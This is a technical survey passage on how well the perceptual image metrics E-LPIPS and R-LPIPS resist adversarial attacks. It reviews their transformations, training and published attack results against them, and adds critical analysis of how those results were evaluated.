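Recent papers still use LPIPS to measure how little their attacks change an image. *T-MLA* (2025), an attack on neural image compression, cites a mean LPIPS of 0.0028 as evidence that its changes are invisible. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes LPIPS and DISTS among its measures of how faithful the attacked images are. These scores may be fair, since both attacks target networks other than the ones that compute the scores. A low LPIPS score would be much weaker evidence that the changes are invisible if an attack used LPIPS in its search.

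## E-LPIPS: averaging over random transformations

An attack on LPIPS fits its perturbation to the exact pixels that enter the network. If someone shifts, flips or darkens both images before measuring the distance, the perturbation may lose much of its effect, while a difference that people can see usually survives. E-LPIPS (Ensembled LPIPS), which Kettunen and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds on this idea. It applies a random transformation to both images, computes their LPIPS distance, and repeats the process with new transformations. The final distance is the average:

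$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\big]$$

Here *T* is the random transformation, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible transformations. Both images get the same *T*. Otherwise, one copy of a photograph might be upside down and the other upright, so identical images could have a large distance.

### Drawing a transformation

Each transformation has five steps:

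1. Shrink the images by a whole-number factor *s* between 1 and 8, replacing each block of *s* × *s* pixels with its average. The probability of a factor is proportional to 1/*s*². A random offset of 0 to *s* − 1 pixels in each direction determines where the blocks begin.
2. Shift the images by 0 to 7 pixels horizontally and vertically, and fill the borders with mirrored pixels.
3. Flip them left to right, flip them top to bottom, and swap the two axes, each with probability one half.
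4. Put the red, green and blue channels in a random order.
5. Multiply each channel by its own random factor between 0.2 and 1.

There are 8 × 8 = 64 shifts, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of flips and swaps, and 6 color orders. A factor *s* allows *s*² offsets, so the eight factors give 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 64 = 204 choices of factor and offset. This makes 64 × 8 × 6 × 204 = 626,688 combinations, not counting the color factors, which vary continuously.

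These combinations are far from equally likely. About 65% of draws use a downscaling factor of 1, 16% use 2 and only 1% use 8. Most draws therefore keep the image at full size, where only 3,072 of the combinations are possible.

Averaging over blocks weakens fine patterns. Suppose an attack changes four neighboring pixels in a row from 100 each to 104, 96, 104 and 96. Averaging in blocks of two gives 100 and 100, which removes the perturbation. An attacker who knew where the blocks began could use 104, 104, 96 and 96 instead, which would average to 104 and 96. But if the blocks begin one pixel later, the middle two pixels average to 100. The random offset therefore forces the attacker to use broader patterns, which are often easier to see.

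Because E-LPIPS puts the color channels in random order, a faint speck on a gray image adds the same distance whether it is in the red, green or blue channel, although people see fine detail much better in green than in blue.

### Changes inside the network

E-LPIPS uses VGG-16, a version of the VGG classifier, and changes how LPIPS uses it in three ways.

First, E-LPIPS compares all convolutional layers, whereas LPIPS uses only the last one at each resolution. E-LPIPS also compares the input pixels directly, with a learned weight, so a pixel change adds to the distance even if it leaves the network's features unchanged.

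Second, it replaces max pooling with average pooling. Pooling shrinks a feature map by reducing each small block to one number. If a block contains 3, 1, 0 and 2, max pooling passes on 3, and the other three numbers can take any value up to 3 without affecting later layers. Average pooling passes on 1.5, which changes if any one of the four changes. Max pooling also sends the gradient back to only one of the four numbers, which makes optimization harder.

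Third, E-LPIPS applies dropout to all layers, setting each response to zero with 1% probability, so an attack can't depend too heavily on any particular response.

### Precision and cost

A single random draw gives a noisy estimate of the distance. If single draws have a standard deviation of 20% of their average, averaging *N* draws reduces the error to 20% divided by √*N*, which is 2% for 100 draws and about 1.2% for 300. Kettunen and colleagues recommend at least 300 draws for precise values. One draw takes about 10% longer than LPIPS with VGG, so 300 draws take roughly 330 times as long as a single LPIPS measurement.

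Ranking images requires less precise distance estimates if all the images share the same transformations and dropout. For example, suppose two candidates have distances of 0.20 and 0.22 from a reference. A draw that darkens the images might lower both distances by 30%, to 0.14 and 0.154, which preserves the ranking. If only the second candidate's measurement used that draw, the distances would be 0.20 and 0.154, and the ranking would reverse. When E-LPIPS is a training loss, one draw per step is generally enough, because the optimizer averages out the noise over many steps.

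### Attacks in both directions

Kettunen and colleagues attacked LPIPS and E-LPIPS on 30 photographs from OpenImages, a public collection. In the first attack, they looked for images that are very different from the source photograph *a* but have a small distance to it. The optimizer pulls the image *x* towards an unrelated photograph *b*:

$$\min_x\;\|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\varepsilon$$

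Here, ε limits the perceptual distance instead of the pixel change. It equals the distance between *a* and a slightly noisy copy of *a*, called the anchor. The attack therefore moves the image as far as it can while keeping its perceptual distance from *a* no greater than the anchor's.

With the VGG version of LPIPS, the attacked images were on average 16.2 times as far from the source as the anchor was, in ℓ2 distance. The ratio was 15.2 for the SqueezeNet version and 3.0 for E-LPIPS. If the anchor's noise had a root mean square error of 3 gray levels, these ratios would correspond to errors of about 49, 46 and 9 gray levels.

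The second attack works in the opposite direction. It raises the perceptual distance as far as possible while keeping the pixel change small:

$$\max_x\;d(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-a\|_2^2\le\varepsilon$$

To compare the metrics, Kettunen and colleagues divided each distance by that metric's average distance between different photographs in the set. On this scale, the attack reached 3.12 for LPIPS with VGG, 1.74 for LPIPS with SqueezeNet, and 0.63 for E-LPIPS. Under LPIPS with VGG, a nearly unchanged photograph was thus more than three times as far from the original as an unrelated photograph is on average.

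A value of 0.63 is a big improvement but still high for two images that differ by a small perturbation. A copy-search system that flagged everything below half the average distance between unrelated photographs would miss such a copy. But Kettunen and colleagues found that, at the same ℓ2 distance, the changes that fooled E-LPIPS were easier to see than those that fooled LPIPS, so some of the increase may be justified.

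Both tests use ℓ2 distance as a stand-in for human judgment, even though the purpose of a perceptual distance is to improve on it. This could favor E-LPIPS in the first attack, because E-LPIPS includes a direct comparison of pixels. The team repeated that attack while adding the changes one group at a time:

| Version | Distance from the source, as a multiple of the anchor's |
|---|---|
| LPIPS (VGG) | 16.3 |
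| + all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| + shifts, rotations and axis swaps | 10.8 |
| + color changes | 6.3 |
| + several scales | 4.6 |
| + dropout (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

*Figures from Kettunen and colleagues.*

Adding the pixel comparison, in the second row, lowers the figure by only 11%, so it accounts for little of the gain by itself. The color changes produce the largest proportional drop, 42%. These percentages depend on the order in which the team added the components, since a later transformation can only fix what the earlier ones left. In a separate comparison, drawing new transformations each time worked better than using a fixed set.

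Using dropout to turn off 1% of the responses hardly changes what the metric measures on average, yet it reduces the attack's reach by about a third. Dropout may close blind spots, but it also makes the gradients noisier, so some of the reduction could come from the optimizer failing to find adversarial images that still exist.

The added robustness did not reduce agreement with human judgments. On BAPPS, E-LPIPS scored 69.16%, between the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS (68.65% and 70.07%). Kettunen and colleagues fitted its feature weights without the transformations and applied the transformations only in testing, so fitting the weights to transformed images might raise the score slightly.

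### Directions that the metric ignores or exaggerates

Both attacks exploit how unevenly LPIPS responds to different changes, which the eigenvalues of *H*, the distance's matrix of second derivatives, describe. A small change of length *r* along a direction with eigenvalue λ produces a distance of

$$d\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2.$$

A tiny λ helps the first attack because even a large change barely affects the distance, while a huge λ helps the second because a small change affects the distance a lot.

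The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, averaged 112,000,000 for LPIPS and 25,600 for E-LPIPS. Because the distance depends on *r*², the square root of the condition number shows how much the metric's sensitivity varies with direction. A change in the direction to which LPIPS is least sensitive must be about 10,600 times as long as one in its most sensitive direction to produce the same distance. For E-LPIPS, it must be 160 times as long.

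A 400×400 color photograph has 480,000 values, so *H* has about 230 billion entries. Kettunen and colleagues therefore used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by *H* until the direction with the largest eigenvalue dominates. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, a vector (1, 1) becomes (4, 1), then (16, 1), then (64, 1). On ten photographs of this size, the largest eigenvalue of E-LPIPS was on average 375 times the mean eigenvalue, compared with 4,540 times for LPIPS.

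The smallest eigenvalues of E-LPIPS are harder to measure because the randomness hides small effects. To measure these and the condition numbers, the team used 64×64 images and a weakened E-LPIPS with no dropout and a fixed set of 256 transformations. The results improved as the set grew, so the full version probably has a lower condition number, but this is an extrapolation.

The eigenvalues of LPIPS also have a higher skewness than those of E-LPIPS, 87.5 compared with 24.1. This suggests that LPIPS has more directions with eigenvalues close to zero, where it hardly responds. Kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are, is about ten times as high for LPIPS as for E-LPIPS.

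A low condition number does not guarantee a good perceptual distance. Squared ℓ2 distance has a condition number of exactly 1, because it is equally sensitive in all directions, yet it predicts human judgments poorly. People notice noise in a clear sky more readily than in grass, so a good metric must also be more sensitive to some changes than to others. The eigenvalues show that E-LPIPS has fewer extremes of sensitivity, but not that the remaining differences in sensitivity match human vision.

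Kettunen and colleagues also used the metrics to average similar images, by searching for the image with the smallest total squared distance to them. Averaging ten noisy copies of a photograph under ℓ2 removes the noise, and averaging ten slightly shifted copies produces a blurred image. The E-LPIPS average keeps much of the originals' grain or sharpness, while the LPIPS average looks even less like them than the ℓ2 average. In another experiment, they generated eight frames between two neighboring video frames, keeping the E-LPIPS distance between consecutive frames small. Many details moved or rotated instead of fading in and out. The optimization is difficult, and the team describes these results as an existence proof that needs more study.

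### Why random transformations failed for classifiers

Researchers had already used random transformations to protect image classifiers, and attackers had defeated those defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or random, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

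A random defense produces a different gradient each time it runs. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether to brighten a pixel, and four runs give gradients of 3, −1, −2 and 2. Two of them have the wrong sign, but the average of 0.5 suggests that brightening will work. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this average at every step of the attack. It is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

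$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

One of the broken defenses resized each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. The strongest attack its designers tested used a small fixed set of these combinations and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They thought covering many more would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs.

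E-LPIPS has about 50 times as many discrete combinations, but that alone offers little protection, because the attacker only has to estimate an average and a small sample is often enough. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten gradients per step against another random defense.

Kettunen and colleagues knew of this result and used EOT in both of their attacks. They say the outcomes differ because an attack on a perceptual distance has to change all the convolutional features, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change the final output. They call the evidence for this preliminary and claim no theoretical guarantee.

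The explanation makes more sense for the first attack than for the second. The first attack must move the image far from the source while keeping its features nearly the same in every layer and under every transformation, which means satisfying many constraints at once. The second only has to raise a sum, and a large change in some of the features could be enough. LPIPS also sums differences from several layers, and both attacks break it easily, so the number of features can matter only in combination with the random transformations.

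Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, provide a partial test of the explanation because they have far more outputs than an ordinary classifier. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that random transformations at first seemed to protect such a network but no longer helped once the attack averaged gradients over ten samples, so having many outputs was not enough to protect it in that case. The comparison is imperfect because an attack on segmentation doesn't have to change the features in every layer.

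### How hard the attack has to try

Testing with EOT can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) protected a classifier with random transformations, which they tuned to make it as robust as possible. Its accuracy on photographs from ten classes was 89.0% without an attack and 70.8% under the usual EOT attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. A better attack with the same limit reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

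The better attack reduced noise in the gradients by averaging the network's outputs over the transformations before computing the loss, giving more weight to the gradient that bypasses parts of the network, and combining several running averages of past gradients. Accuracy leveled off only after more than a thousand steps. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, the two attacks were much closer, with 33.8% accuracy under the usual attack and 29.9% under the better one.

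Not all of these improvements would help against E-LPIPS. The usual attack averaged the losses of the transformed images, whereas the classifier averaged its predictions before making a decision, so the attack optimized a slightly different quantity. E-LPIPS is an average of distances, so averaging the gradients of those distances gives the correct gradient. Kettunen and colleagues also used Adam, an optimizer that already keeps a running average of past gradients.

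Every transformation in E-LPIPS also has an exact gradient, so attacks on it don't need approximate gradients, another common cause of weak attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a similar defense that used only transformations with exact gradients. Its accuracy was 65% under an attack that approximated those gradients and 26% under one that used the exact gradients.

A more recent defense, "ensemble everything everywhere," has even more in common with E-LPIPS. It feeds a classifier randomly altered copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. A standard set of attacks left 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with more classes. Attacks adapted to the defense reduced accuracy to 11% and 14%, with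 the same limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel value.

Much of that drop came from attacking a simplified copy of the classifier, which took a plain average of the layers' predictions, and then using the resulting images on the original. E-LPIPS has no comparable component to remove, except perhaps dropout. Using more steps and up to 100 gradients per step also made the attack on the classifier more effective.

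This case also weakens the indirect evidence for E-LPIPS. Large perturbations crafted against the protected classifier often resembled the class the attacker was aiming for, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness. Yet small perturbations still fooled the classifier easily. The natural-looking averages and in-between frames from E-LPIPS are likewise encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how it would hold up under a better attack.

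There are also doubts about whether randomness itself helps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defenses rarely benefit from randomness without a principled reason for it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) replaced several random defenses with deterministic versions and found them no less robust. If E-LPIPS follows this pattern, its robustness comes from combining many views of the image rather than from their unpredictability.

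Unpredictability can even help an attacker who can retry. Suppose a copy filter uses one random draw per upload, and an altered picture has a 5% chance of getting past it each time. After 20 uploads, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Averaging 300 draws makes the result nearly the same each time, so the attacker gains much less from repeated uploads.

No one appears to have published a stronger direct attack on E-LPIPS since 2019, so the evidence that it resists white-box attacks still comes mainly from the original test on 30 photographs. A convincing retest would use many more steps, with many more gradients per step, attack a version without dropout, and check each result with several hundred new transformations.

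### Attacks carried over from LPIPS

Ghildyal and Liu included E-LPIPS in their 2023 transfer test, which used images built to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. The table compares E-LPIPS with LPIPS with VGG, the type of network E-LPIPS uses. Each figure is the share of a metric's correct rankings that the attack reversed.

| Attack | E-LPIPS, % reversed | LPIPS (VGG), % reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 21 | 6 |
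| PGD, 10 steps | 21 | 19 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 26 | 35 |
| Spatial + PGD, 5 steps | 23 | 12 |
| Spatial + PGD, 10 steps | 26 | 28 |
| Spatial + PGD, 20 steps | 33 | 43 |

*Figures from Ghildyal and Liu.*

E-LPIPS does better than LPIPS only against the stronger attacks. Before any attack, E-LPIPS ranks 90% of the triplets correctly and LPIPS 85%. The spatial attack alone lowers these figures to 71% and 80%, so E-LPIPS loses more than three times as large a share of its correct rankings. After the spatial attack and 20 steps of PGD, E-LPIPS ranks 60% correctly and LPIPS 49%.

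Oddly, the mildest attacks reverse many of E-LPIPS's rankings, while stronger attacks reverse relatively few more. Chance may partly explain this, because the metric is random and can reverse a close ranking even when the images are unchanged. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test of a random classifier needs enough samples to approximate its average output before an attack counts as successful. Tests of a random distance such as E-LPIPS should meet the same requirement.

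At least half of the 21% must still come from the attack itself rather than from chance. If E-LPIPS had a 90% probability of ranking each triplet correctly, independently on every run, a second run without any attack would reverse 10% of the rankings that were correct the first time. This is the maximum at 90% accuracy, because fewer correct rankings reverse if some triplets are more reliable than others.

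E-LPIPS did much better on the PieAPP images, where the transferred PGD attacks reversed 8 of its 554 correct rankings (1.4%), compared with 11% for LPIPS with VGG. These images are larger, 256 pixels across instead of 64, which may have helped. Shrinking a 64-pixel patch by a factor of 8 leaves about 8×8 pixels, too few to show much of the picture.

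## R-LPIPS: training the distance against attacks

Kettunen and colleagues fitted E-LPIPS to ordinary images and relied on random transformations to weaken attacks. R-LPIPS (Robust LPIPS) instead uses adversarial images in the fitting. Ghazanfari and colleagues, who presented it at a workshop in 2023, doubted that an ensemble would be enough, because Athalye and colleagues had shown that ensembles of classifiers could be broken. Adversarial training had a better record against attacks. R-LPIPS also keeps the LPIPS formula and a single AlexNet, so it takes no longer to compute than LPIPS, whereas a precise E-LPIPS value needs hundreds of random draws.

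### One training step

R-LPIPS learns from the same BAPPS triplets as LPIPS, with a reference *x* and two distorted patches *x*₀ and *x*₁, and the same kind of small network *g* predicts the human votes from the two distances. The new part is a perturbation δ, which training adds to *x*₀ and makes as harmful as possible:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_{\mathrm{ce}}\Big[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\Big]$$

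Here *w* are the channel weights of the distance *d*, θ are the parameters of *g*, and *h* is the human vote, taken below as the share of people who chose *x*₁. The cross-entropy loss is small when the predicted probability is close to *h*.

Suppose both voters chose *x*₀, so *h* = 0. The distances are 0.20 for *x*₀ and 0.30 for *x*₁, and *g* gives a probability of 0.2 that people choose *x*₁. The loss is −ln(0.8), or 0.22. One training step then goes as follows:

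1. PGD searches for the change to *x*₀ that raises the loss most. Because people chose *x*₀, this means pushing *x*₀ away from the reference, say to a distance of 0.36.
2. The distance of *x*₁ stays at 0.30, since nothing has changed in that patch.
3. From 0.36 and 0.30, *g* now gives a probability of 0.65 that people choose *x*₁. The loss rises to −ln(0.35), or 1.05.
4. The optimizer adjusts *w* and θ to reduce this larger loss. Lowering the weights of the channels in which the attack caused the largest differences brings the distance of *x*₀ back down.

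If both voters had chosen *x*₁, PGD would have pulled *x*₀ towards the reference instead. Training therefore covers attacks that make a good image look bad and those that make a bad image look good. When the voters split, *h* is one half, and PGD pushes the prediction in whichever direction is easier.

Training perturbs only *x*₀, but the distances to *x*₀ and *x*₁ use the same weights, so any protection should carry over to *x*₁. It does at least in part, since R-LPIPS scores 60.9% on average and LPIPS 57.9% when PGD attacks only *x*₁ in the BAPPS tests described below.

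### What reweighting can and cannot do

R-LPIPS uses the same AlexNet features as LPIPS and differs only in how much each of the 1,152 channels counts. Ghazanfari and colleagues state in their conclusion that training changed only the channel weights. Their objective is consistent with this, since it minimizes over *w* and θ and contains no AlexNet parameters. Their abstract, however, describes R-LPIPS as using "adversarially trained deep features," which suggests that they retrained AlexNet.

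Reweighting helps if some channels react more strongly to attacks than to visible changes. Suppose blurring a patch adds 0.04 to the distance through channel A and 0.01 through channel B, while an invisible attack adds 0.09 and 0.01. With equal weights, the attack adds 0.10 in total, twice the blur's 0.05. Halving the weight of channel A divides its contributions by four, so the attack's total falls to 0.0325 and the blur's to 0.02, a ratio of about 1.6. Removing channel A leaves both totals at 0.01.

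No other weights would do better in this example, because the ratio of attack to blur always lies between its values in the individual channels, and the lowest of these is 1, in channel B. Reweighting also can't separate the blur from the attack within a channel, because both affect the distance through the same number.

The example favors R-LPIPS because it keeps the attack fixed. An attacker who knows the new weights can run PGD again and look for a pattern that disturbs channel B. Preventing this requires training the AlexNet encoder itself so that it responds differently to the image.

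Lower weights can also make the metric miss differences between images. Without channel A, it loses four fifths of its response to blur. If a metric hardly responds to anything, an attacker will find it difficult to increase the distance, but the metric will also rate very different images as similar, which violates the first of Kettunen and colleagues' two conditions.

### The original results on BAPPS

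Ghazanfari and colleagues trained one version against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ2 attacks, and adopted the ℓ∞ version as R-LPIPS. The table shows its 2AFC scores beside those of LPIPS, with and without a PGD attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. As in the original BAPPS scoring, a metric's score for each comparison is the share of voters whose choice matches the metric's.

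| Distortion | LPIPS, no attack | R-LPIPS, no attack | LPIPS, *x*₀ attacked | R-LPIPS, *x*₀ attacked | LPIPS, both attacked | R-LPIPS, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 74.6 | 70.9 | 64.2 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| CNN-based | 83.5 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 75.2 | 68.9 | 73.7 |
| Super-resolution | 71.4 | 71.8 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Deblurring | 60.9 | 60.8 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 57.5 |
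| Colorization | 65.5 | 65.6 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 54.8 | 59.5 |
| Frame interpolation | 63.0 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 | 59.0 |
| Average | 69.8 | 69.2 | 59.9 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 62.5 |

*Figures in %, from Ghazanfari and colleagues; the averages follow from their figures.*

Attacking *x*₀ lowers the average score of LPIPS by 9.9 points and that of R-LPIPS by 6.9, so adversarial training reduces the drop by about 30%. Under this attack, R-LPIPS improves most over LPIPS on the CNN-based distortions (75.2% against 70.0%). On colorization, it scores slightly lower than LPIPS (58.0% against 58.7%), although it scores higher there when PGD attacks *x*₁ or both patches. Across all three choices of target, R-LPIPS outperforms LPIPS in 17 of 18 comparisons.

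The score without an attack drops most on traditional distortions, from 74.6% to 70.9%. These include noise and JPEG compression, which may well affect the same fine-detail channels that attacks exploit. On the other five types, the score without an attack changes by half a point or less.

The gains are smaller against an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1.0, where the average score with *x*₀ attacked is 65.9% for LPIPS and 67.0% for R-LPIPS. On traditional distortions, R-LPIPS scores lower even under this attack (69.6% against 71.2%), so the loss of agreement on clean images outweighs the protection. The version trained against ℓ2 attacks keeps more of its clean score on traditional distortions (73.2%) but gains less against the ℓ∞ attack (61.3% on average).

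### Signs of a weak attack

LPIPS itself holds up surprisingly well in these tests. Each test triplet has five votes, so a ranking that goes against the majority scores at most 0.4, and an attack that made every ranking wrong would leave a score of 40% or less. PGD left LPIPS at 59.9%, so at least 33% of its rankings must still have matched the majority.

Ghildyal and Liu's PGD attack was far more effective against the same AlexNet version of LPIPS. It left only 20.4% of rankings correct on triplets with unanimous votes, where the two candidates usually differ most. Its budget was 3.8 gray levels, and Ghazanfari and colleagues' budget was at least as large. They do not state the pixel scale for their 8/255, but it equals 8 gray levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 4 if they run from −1 to 1.

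The scores with both patches attacked also suggest that the attack is weak. An attacker who may change both patches can always leave one alone, so the best attack on both should lower the score at least as much as the best attack on one. Yet on frame interpolation, R-LPIPS scores 53.8% when PGD attacks only *x*₁ and 59.0% when it attacks both, so PGD evidently missed much better attacks on the pair. PGD maximizes the training loss rather than directly lowering the score, which could explain small reversals but probably not one of five points.

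The improvement over LPIPS is still some evidence of robustness, since both metrics were tested against the same kind of attack. But a defense that helps against a weak attack may help much less against a strong one.

### Smaller distances or a changed scale?

Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the features directly, on the validation photographs of ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They call this attack OPT. It makes the features of the altered photograph as different as possible from those of the original:

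$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05}\;\mathrm{MSE}\big[\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(x)\big]$$

Here φ(*x*) stands for the weighted features of *x*, and MSE is the mean squared error. This attack pushed LPIPS above 0.5 for nearly all of the photographs. R-LPIPS gave very small distances on the same images, and its values did not overlap with those of LPIPS. When the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself, the distances rose but stayed well below 0.5.

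Small values alone don't show robustness. Halving every channel weight in LPIPS would cut every distance to a quarter, so an attacked image at 0.8 would drop to 0.2. But the metric would rank every pair of images as before, and an attack would reverse the same rankings. Nothing in the R-LPIPS objective fixes the scale, because *g* can learn to predict votes from small distances as well as large ones. Some of the gap between the two sets of values could therefore come from smaller weights overall.

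The 0.5 threshold adds to the problem. Ghazanfari and colleagues took it from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, where Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS without learned weights and took the square root of the total, which the usual formula does not do. A distance of 0.5 on their scale is 0.25 before the square root, and learned weights change it again. The threshold therefore does not carry over directly even to standard LPIPS, and nobody has calibrated it for R-LPIPS.

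The changes may also have been visible in some photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 is nearly 13 gray levels. In the viewing test by Laidlaw and colleagues, people noticed 39% of attacks limited to 8 levels. A metric should assign more than a tiny distance to a change that viewers can see.

Measuring an attack's effect relative to other changes would remove the scale problem. Kettunen and colleagues did this for E-LPIPS by dividing each distance by the average distance between different photographs. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) instead compares an attack with harmless edits. An attack limited to 8/255 on a vision-language model produced an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for resaving the image as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing.

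On that evidence, the attack is about as large as a minor crop and 11 times as large as the JPEG change. Smaller weights throughout would lower all three distances but leave these ratios unchanged. Ghazanfari and colleagues don't report such a comparison for R-LPIPS or its scores for pairs of clearly different photographs. Their 2AFC results are better evidence than the distances from OPT because rankings don't depend on scale.

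### Classifier attacks with a perceptual limit

A perceptual distance can also set the limit in an attack on something else. Most attacks on image classifiers limit the change to each pixel value, but this excludes some changes that people would miss, such as a slight warp or a small shift in color. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS as the limit instead:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

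Here *f* is the classifier, *y* is the correct class, and *L* is the amount by which the highest wrong-class score exceeds the correct class's score. The network that computes φ can be the classifier itself or a separate network such as AlexNet.

This limit is harder to work with than a pixel budget, because the allowed images form a complicated shape. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) deals with this one small step at a time. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, a small change δ alters the features by about *J*δ. PPGD looks for the step that raises the loss most while keeping the length of *J*δ below a step size η. The solution points in the direction

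$$\delta\propto(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\nabla L.$$

For example, suppose an image can be changed in two directions. One unit in direction A raises the loss by 2 and the feature distance by 4, and one unit in direction B raises each by 1. If the two directions affect separate features, *J*ᵀ*J* has entries 16 and 1 on its diagonal, and the step is proportional to (2/16, 1/1), or (0.125, 1). An ordinary gradient step would move farther along A, because the loss rises faster there. PPGD moves almost entirely along B, because B raises the loss more per unit of perceptual distance. If the image exceeds the distance limit, PPGD brings it back with an approximate projection.

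The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows steadily beyond it. With ε = 0.5 and λ = 10, the penalty is 1 for an image at a distance of 0.6. The attack adjusts λ as it runs so that the final image satisfies the limit. LPA reduced accuracy to 2.4% on the most robust ImageNet-100 classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues studied.

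They also trained classifiers against a faster form of LPA, a method they call perceptual adversarial training (PAT). On ImageNet-100, they tested classifiers against five other kinds of attack and counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all five. PAT reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training against ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% for training against ℓ∞ attacks.

Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the PPGD and LPA attacks and called the new versions R-PPGD and R-LPA. They tested them on two PAT classifiers for CIFAR-10. During training, the distance limit was computed from the classifier's own features for PAT-self and from a separate AlexNet for PAT-AlexNet. All four attacks had a limit of 0.5, measured with LPIPS or R-LPIPS.

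| Attack | Metric that sets the limit | PAT-AlexNet | PAT-self |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | LPIPS | 26.6 | 13.1 |
| R-PPGD | R-LPIPS | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| LPA | LPIPS | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| R-LPA | R-LPIPS | 0.2 | 0.0 |

*Accuracy under attack, in %, from Ghazanfari and colleagues.*

PAT-AlexNet's accuracy under PPGD falls from 26.6% to 4.3% when the attack is limited by R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that R-LPIPS makes the attacks stronger. But the same numerical limit can allow larger changes under one metric than under the other. If R-LPIPS gave half the LPIPS distance for every pair of images, an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5 would allow LPIPS distances of up to 1.0. The attacks would then succeed more often simply because they could change the images more.

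A more favorable explanation is that LPIPS exaggerates some invisible changes, so an LPIPS limit wrongly rules them out. A better metric would allow them, and an attack that used them would expose real weaknesses in the classifiers. The low accuracies fit both explanations. A viewing test could distinguish between them, but Ghazanfari and colleagues did not run one and judged the perturbations invisible from sample images. A fair comparison would set the limits so that people notice the two kinds of attack equally often, and then compare accuracy.

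### The 2025 retest

Croce and colleagues retested R-LPIPS in 2025 as a baseline for their own robust metrics. They used 100 iterations of APGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 3. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 BAPPS triplets of each type.

| Test set | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 4/255, % | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 3, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPPS, traditional | 75.7 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
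| BAPPS, CNN-based | 87.5 | 20.8 | 31.3 |
| BAPPS, super-resolution | 76.1 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| BAPPS, deblurring | 63.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| BAPPS, colorization | 67.4 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| BAPPS, frame interpolation | 66.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| BAPPS, average | 72.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| NIGHTS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |

*R-LPIPS figures from Croce and colleagues.*

The paper's main table gives the same two robust BAPPS averages, 7.0% and 12.3%, for both R-LPIPS and a version of LipSim, a later metric. The detailed results in the appendix show that the error is in the LipSim rows. The six R-LPIPS figures for each attack do average 7.0% and 12.3%, while that version of LipSim has 5.8% and 15.1%.

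The 7.0% accuracy is not directly comparable to the 62.4% in the original test because the scoring rules differ. Croce and colleagues treat each triplet as having one correct answer, presumably the majority's choice, so a fully successful attack lowers accuracy to 0%. This rule also explains why the clean score is higher than in the original test, 72.8% against 69.2%, since a metric that matches the choice of four voters out of five now gets full credit instead of 0.8.

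Scoring explains only part of the gap. To score 62.4% in the original test, R-LPIPS must have matched the majority on at least 37% of the attacked triplets, by the same reasoning as for LPIPS above. In the retest, it matched the majority on 7.0%.

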